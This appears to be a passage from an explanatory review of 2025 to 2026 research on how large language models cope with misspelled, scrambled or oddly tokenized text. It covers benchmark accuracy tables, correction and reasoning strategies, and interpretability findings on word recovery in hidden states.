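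Singh and colleagues asked three people to compare GPT-4's corrections of text with human ones. The raters preferred GPT-4's 73% of the time on learners' sentences and 68% on essays. But GPT-4 sometimes changed more than the errors. Although the prompt had asked it to keep as much of the original as possible, it translated the foreign words "frigo" and "amianto" in an English sentence into "fridge" and "asbestos".

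Lee and Lee tested KoGEC, a separate program for correcting Korean, and found little or no benefit. They also tried warning the model that the question might contain typos, and asking it to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy averaged over all typo rates and the four kinds of typo that affect letters inside syllables.

| Model | No typos | Typos | Corrector first | Warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
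|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 39.4% | 42.1% |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2% | 43.4% | 43.2% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 48.5% |

The corrector slightly lowered the average accuracy of all four models. It repaired some typos but missed those that formed another valid syllable, and it sometimes rewrote a badly damaged question, turning one about "accounting information" into one about "information". On maths problems, it often produced empty or endlessly repeating text, even when the question had no typos. KoGEC was built to correct grammatical errors, so a program trained on these typos might do better, as Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser did in English.

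The warning helped one model a little and made Qwen3-4B worse. On maths problems without typos, it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34.0% to 18.0%.

Step-by-step reasoning raised every model's accuracy on both misspelled and correctly spelled exam questions, but it usually did not make the models less sensitive to typos. A.X-3.1-Light's accuracy without typos rose from 49.5% to 57.1%, while the drop caused by typos grew from 2.9 to 4.3 points. The drop also grew for two of the other three models.

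Reasoning produces much longer outputs, so Lee and Lee also trained a simple detector to recognise typos from the model's internal activity and trigger reasoning only when it found them. This kept most of the improvement on misspelled questions with about 37% less output. The detector needs access to that internal activity, so users of a commercial service could not add it themselves.

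## How large language models recover misspelled words, 2025 to 2026

Accuracy on misspelled questions shows how often a model recovers the meaning, but not how it does so. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, looked for the mechanism by damaging text far more than an ordinary typist would. They altered 30% to 100% of the words in GSM8K's school maths problems, leaving numerals and very short words alone, mainly in two ways:

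- **Four edits:** A program deletes an inner letter, replaces a character with a lookalike or neighbouring key, swaps two adjacent characters and inserts a random letter, in that order. "World" becomes "wold", then "w0ld", "w0dl" and finally "w0adl".
- **Shuffling:** The program puts all the letters in random order, including the first and last. "World" becomes "rodlw".

The table shows accuracy for five of their set-ups, without a reasoning mode except where noted.

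| Model | Clean | 30% of words edited | All edited | 30% shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3% | 69.0% | 11.9% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 71.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 26.5% | 0.8% |

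Shuffling a word keeps all its letters, although shuffled text looks worse to a human reader. The four edits remove two letters and add two wrong ones, so "w0adl" keeps only three letters of "world", and a word as short as "two" keeps only one. Some of the edited problems probably have no recoverable answer, because the program could damage number words, which MulTypo leaves intact. Editing 30% of the words also averages 1.2 edits per eligible word, compared with 0.7 typos per word at MulTypo's highest rate.

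No single kind of edit lowered accuracy by more than 40% on its own, but all four together left almost no correct answers. Deletions lowered accuracy the most, and random insertions, which remove no letters, lowered it the least.

Larger models generally did better, and a reasoning mode usually helped. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 71.6% to 81.5% when 30% of the words were shuffled, but lowered the larger Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0% when every word was shuffled. Comparisons between Llama and the other models are less reliable because Zhuo and colleagues instructed Llama in English and the others in Chinese.

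### Broken tokens or wrong letters

To separate the effect of wrong letters from that of unfamiliar tokens, Zhuo and colleagues gave models correctly spelled problems split into unusual tokens. Qwen3-30B scored 93.5% when each word was split at a random point and 91.4% when the text was split into single characters. Splitting every word lowered the score by at most 2.7 points, while shuffling the letters in every word lowered it by 53.4. A model of this size therefore struggles mostly with wrong or misplaced letters, and the number of tokens matters little.

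Small models have more trouble reading words split into pieces. Qwen3-0.6B's score fell from 58.9% to 24.0% when it was given text as single characters. *Broken Tokens?* reports similar tests on 20 benchmarks with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. With single characters, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%.

Tokenization still matters when it puts a wrong letter in the same token as a right one. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%. Inserting two A's each time did less harm. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter, and when the researchers forced every character into its own token, one "A" no longer did more harm than two.

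Language models appear to treat text split into unusual tokens as misspelled even when every letter is correct. *Broken Tokens?* reports that models with only pre-training answered such text with misspellings, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction tuning largely eliminated these misspellings. The untuned models' replies sometimes still fitted the question, so tuning may have taught models more about answering fluently than about understanding the split words.

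### Rewriting the question first

Zhuo and colleagues expected models to write out a clean copy of the problem and then solve it, as a person might. Qwen3-30B usually attempted a copy without being asked, doing so for 97% of the problems with 30% of their words edited and about 99% of the shuffled problems. Many copies contained errors, including just over half of those for fully shuffled text.

To find out whether copying helps, they told the model either to rewrite the problem or not to.

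| Words altered | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% edited | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| 50% edited | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| 70% edited | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| 30% shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| All shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

Rewriting partly shuffled text gained 7 to 9 points over leaving it unchanged, but gained nothing when every word was scrambled. On edited text, rewriting made almost no difference at 30% and lowered accuracy at 50% and 70%. As with word recognisers, replacing a typo with a plausible wrong word may do more harm than leaving it.

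The copies were probably worse than the published counts suggest. Qwen3-30B itself judged whether each copy was accurate. With 30% of the words edited, it solved only 70% of the problems whose copies it had judged accurate, compared with 94% of clean problems.

Rewriting helped most against a third kind of noise, invisible characters inserted after every visible one, which leaves all the letters in place and in order. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4%. Its score rose to 66.0% with an instruction to remove the noise, and to 78.8% with a worked example in the prompt.

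The model's copies show no sign that it followed an explicit rule, such as skipping the noise and copying one letter at a time. It wrote "the" as a single token, even when the worked example spelled out its clean text character by character. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers each word implicitly, before it writes anything. This evidence is indirect, since a model could apply a rule internally and still write whole words. For shuffled words, they suggest that the way the model encodes positions lets attention treat nearby letters as a group, but they did not test this.

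### Rebuilding words inside the model

Other researchers have looked for this recovery in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token in each layer. Kaplan and colleagues found that models assemble words from their tokens in the early and middle layers. Attention carries information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one, and the model then retrieves a representation of the whole word. For 23% of the words with several tokens, however, the researchers could never decode the word from its last token.

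In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need these rebuilt words. They gave three models correctly spelled questions split into single characters, then converted each hidden state into the five vocabulary entries that matched it best. At the best layer, these entries included about 96% of the text's normal tokens for Gemma-2-9B, 56% to 71% for Llama-3.2-3B and 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B.

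They also subtracted the part of the hidden states that represented the right word. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction started in the early layers, but changed little when it started in later ones. Blocking attention between the letters of the same word in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words, and blocking it from the early layers onwards also lowered accuracy.

The recovery score does not explain the differences between models. Llama recovered more words than Qwen, yet it lost 31 to 36 points when reading single characters, while Qwen lost only 2 to 9. These experiments also used correctly spelled words, so they help explain why broken tokens do little harm, but not how a model deals with a wrong letter.

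### Letters and context

A model can identify a misspelled word from its remaining letters, from the surrounding text, or from both. *Word Form Matters* (2025) compares these sources in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers scrambled some or all of the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the scrambled word's last token and that of the original word.

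The similarity was nearly perfect by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Replacing the rest of the sentence with underscores hardly changed either result. However, the test favours letters over context because every word had at least ten letters and few other English words could fit. These models also process text from left to right, so the text after a word cannot affect that word's hidden state.

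Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often English words become identical when the order of their letters is lost. They alphabetically sorted the inner letters of each of the 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, which leaves the same information as the semi-character network's unordered letters. Only 0.12% of the words then matched another word. When they sorted the first and last letters too, the share was 1.27%.

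Ambiguity is more common in running text because some of these words are very frequent. The study's word frequencies imply that they make up about 2.5% of the corpus's roughly 100 million words with inner sorting and about 36% with full sorting. Full sorting makes "with" identical to "whit" and "how" identical to "who".

Context usually resolves the ambiguity. When Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word and had BERT choose between the candidates, it chose correctly 96.6% of the time for inner sorting and 97.0% for full sorting. But the surrounding text was correctly spelled, and a program that always chose the more common word might also score well. When the correct word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre", BERT chose correctly only 39% of the time.

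They also trained three miniature versions of BERT on Wikipedia. The average score on the GLUE language tasks was 71.2 out of 100 with normal text, 67.5 with sorted inner letters and 69.4 with all letters sorted. Training for four times as long raised the score for sorted inner letters to 70.9 but left the score for all letters sorted unchanged, which they take as a sign that fixed first and last letters preserve useful information. They did not train the normal model for longer, so the remaining gap may be larger than it looks. Sorting also gives each word one fixed spelling, so these models never had to recognise new scrambles. The study did not test large language models, so it provides little evidence about them.

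*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* gives context a larger role. The researchers looked for neurons that responded more to a typo than to a correctly spelled word split into the same number of tokens. In Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, many of these neurons were in the middle layers. Earlier work had linked those layers to combining information from across a text, so the researchers infer that models use wider context to repair typos, though they did not test this by removing the context.

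The neurons also contribute when the text has no typos. Switching off the 0.5% that responded most to typos lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 86% to 73% on questions with one typo and from 100% to 84% on questions with none. The method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

### Following the damage through the layers

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of typos and five other alterations on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and two Qwen2.5 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Mistyping 5% of the characters changed about half of GPT-2's output, while replacing 5% of the tokens changed 18% and replacing 5% of the words with synonyms changed 13%. These effects are hard to compare because mistyping 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words.

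Typos and random character noise also changed GPT-2's hidden states the most. But the researchers compared the states position by position, and a typo that adds a token shifts every later token, which may account for much of the difference. They looked for internal repair by copying the output of single attention heads from a clean run into a damaged one, but only for replaced and reordered tokens, so this test gives no direct evidence about typos.

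*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) avoided the alignment problem by averaging the hidden states over the whole text. It measured the difference at each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the averages for the clean and damaged text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, typos and other noise caused a large early difference that shrank by a fifth to three fifths before the final layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference usually grew towards the output. Among Qwen2.5 models, this growth was stronger at 14 billion parameters than at 7 or 1.5 billion.

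A larger change in a model's hidden states does not necessarily mean more mistakes. With three further kinds of typo, Llama-3-8B's final hidden states changed about five times as much as Phi-3.5's, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%. Restoring the hidden states from correctly spelled text recovered the most answers when done in early layers, even in Llama, where the difference was largest near the final layer. Finding where to repair the hidden states was easier than adding a repair, because small trained add-ons did the most harm in those early layers.

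Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied five models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They damaged words in four ways, one of which was scrambling the inner letters, and then replaced hidden states with those from the undamaged text. In early layers, the replacement had the most effect at the damaged words. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged words and finally to the last position, where the model produces its answer. This pattern is weak evidence of a special repair process, because any change in the input has to reach the last position to affect the answer.

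A simple classifier that read the first layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt could also partly predict failures before the model answered. Given one prompt that the model would get wrong and one that it would get right, the classifier rated the first as riskier 78% of the time on average. Flagging the tenth of prompts it rated riskiest caught 16% to 33% of the failures. The test mixed lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the classifier may partly have been measuring the amount of damage.
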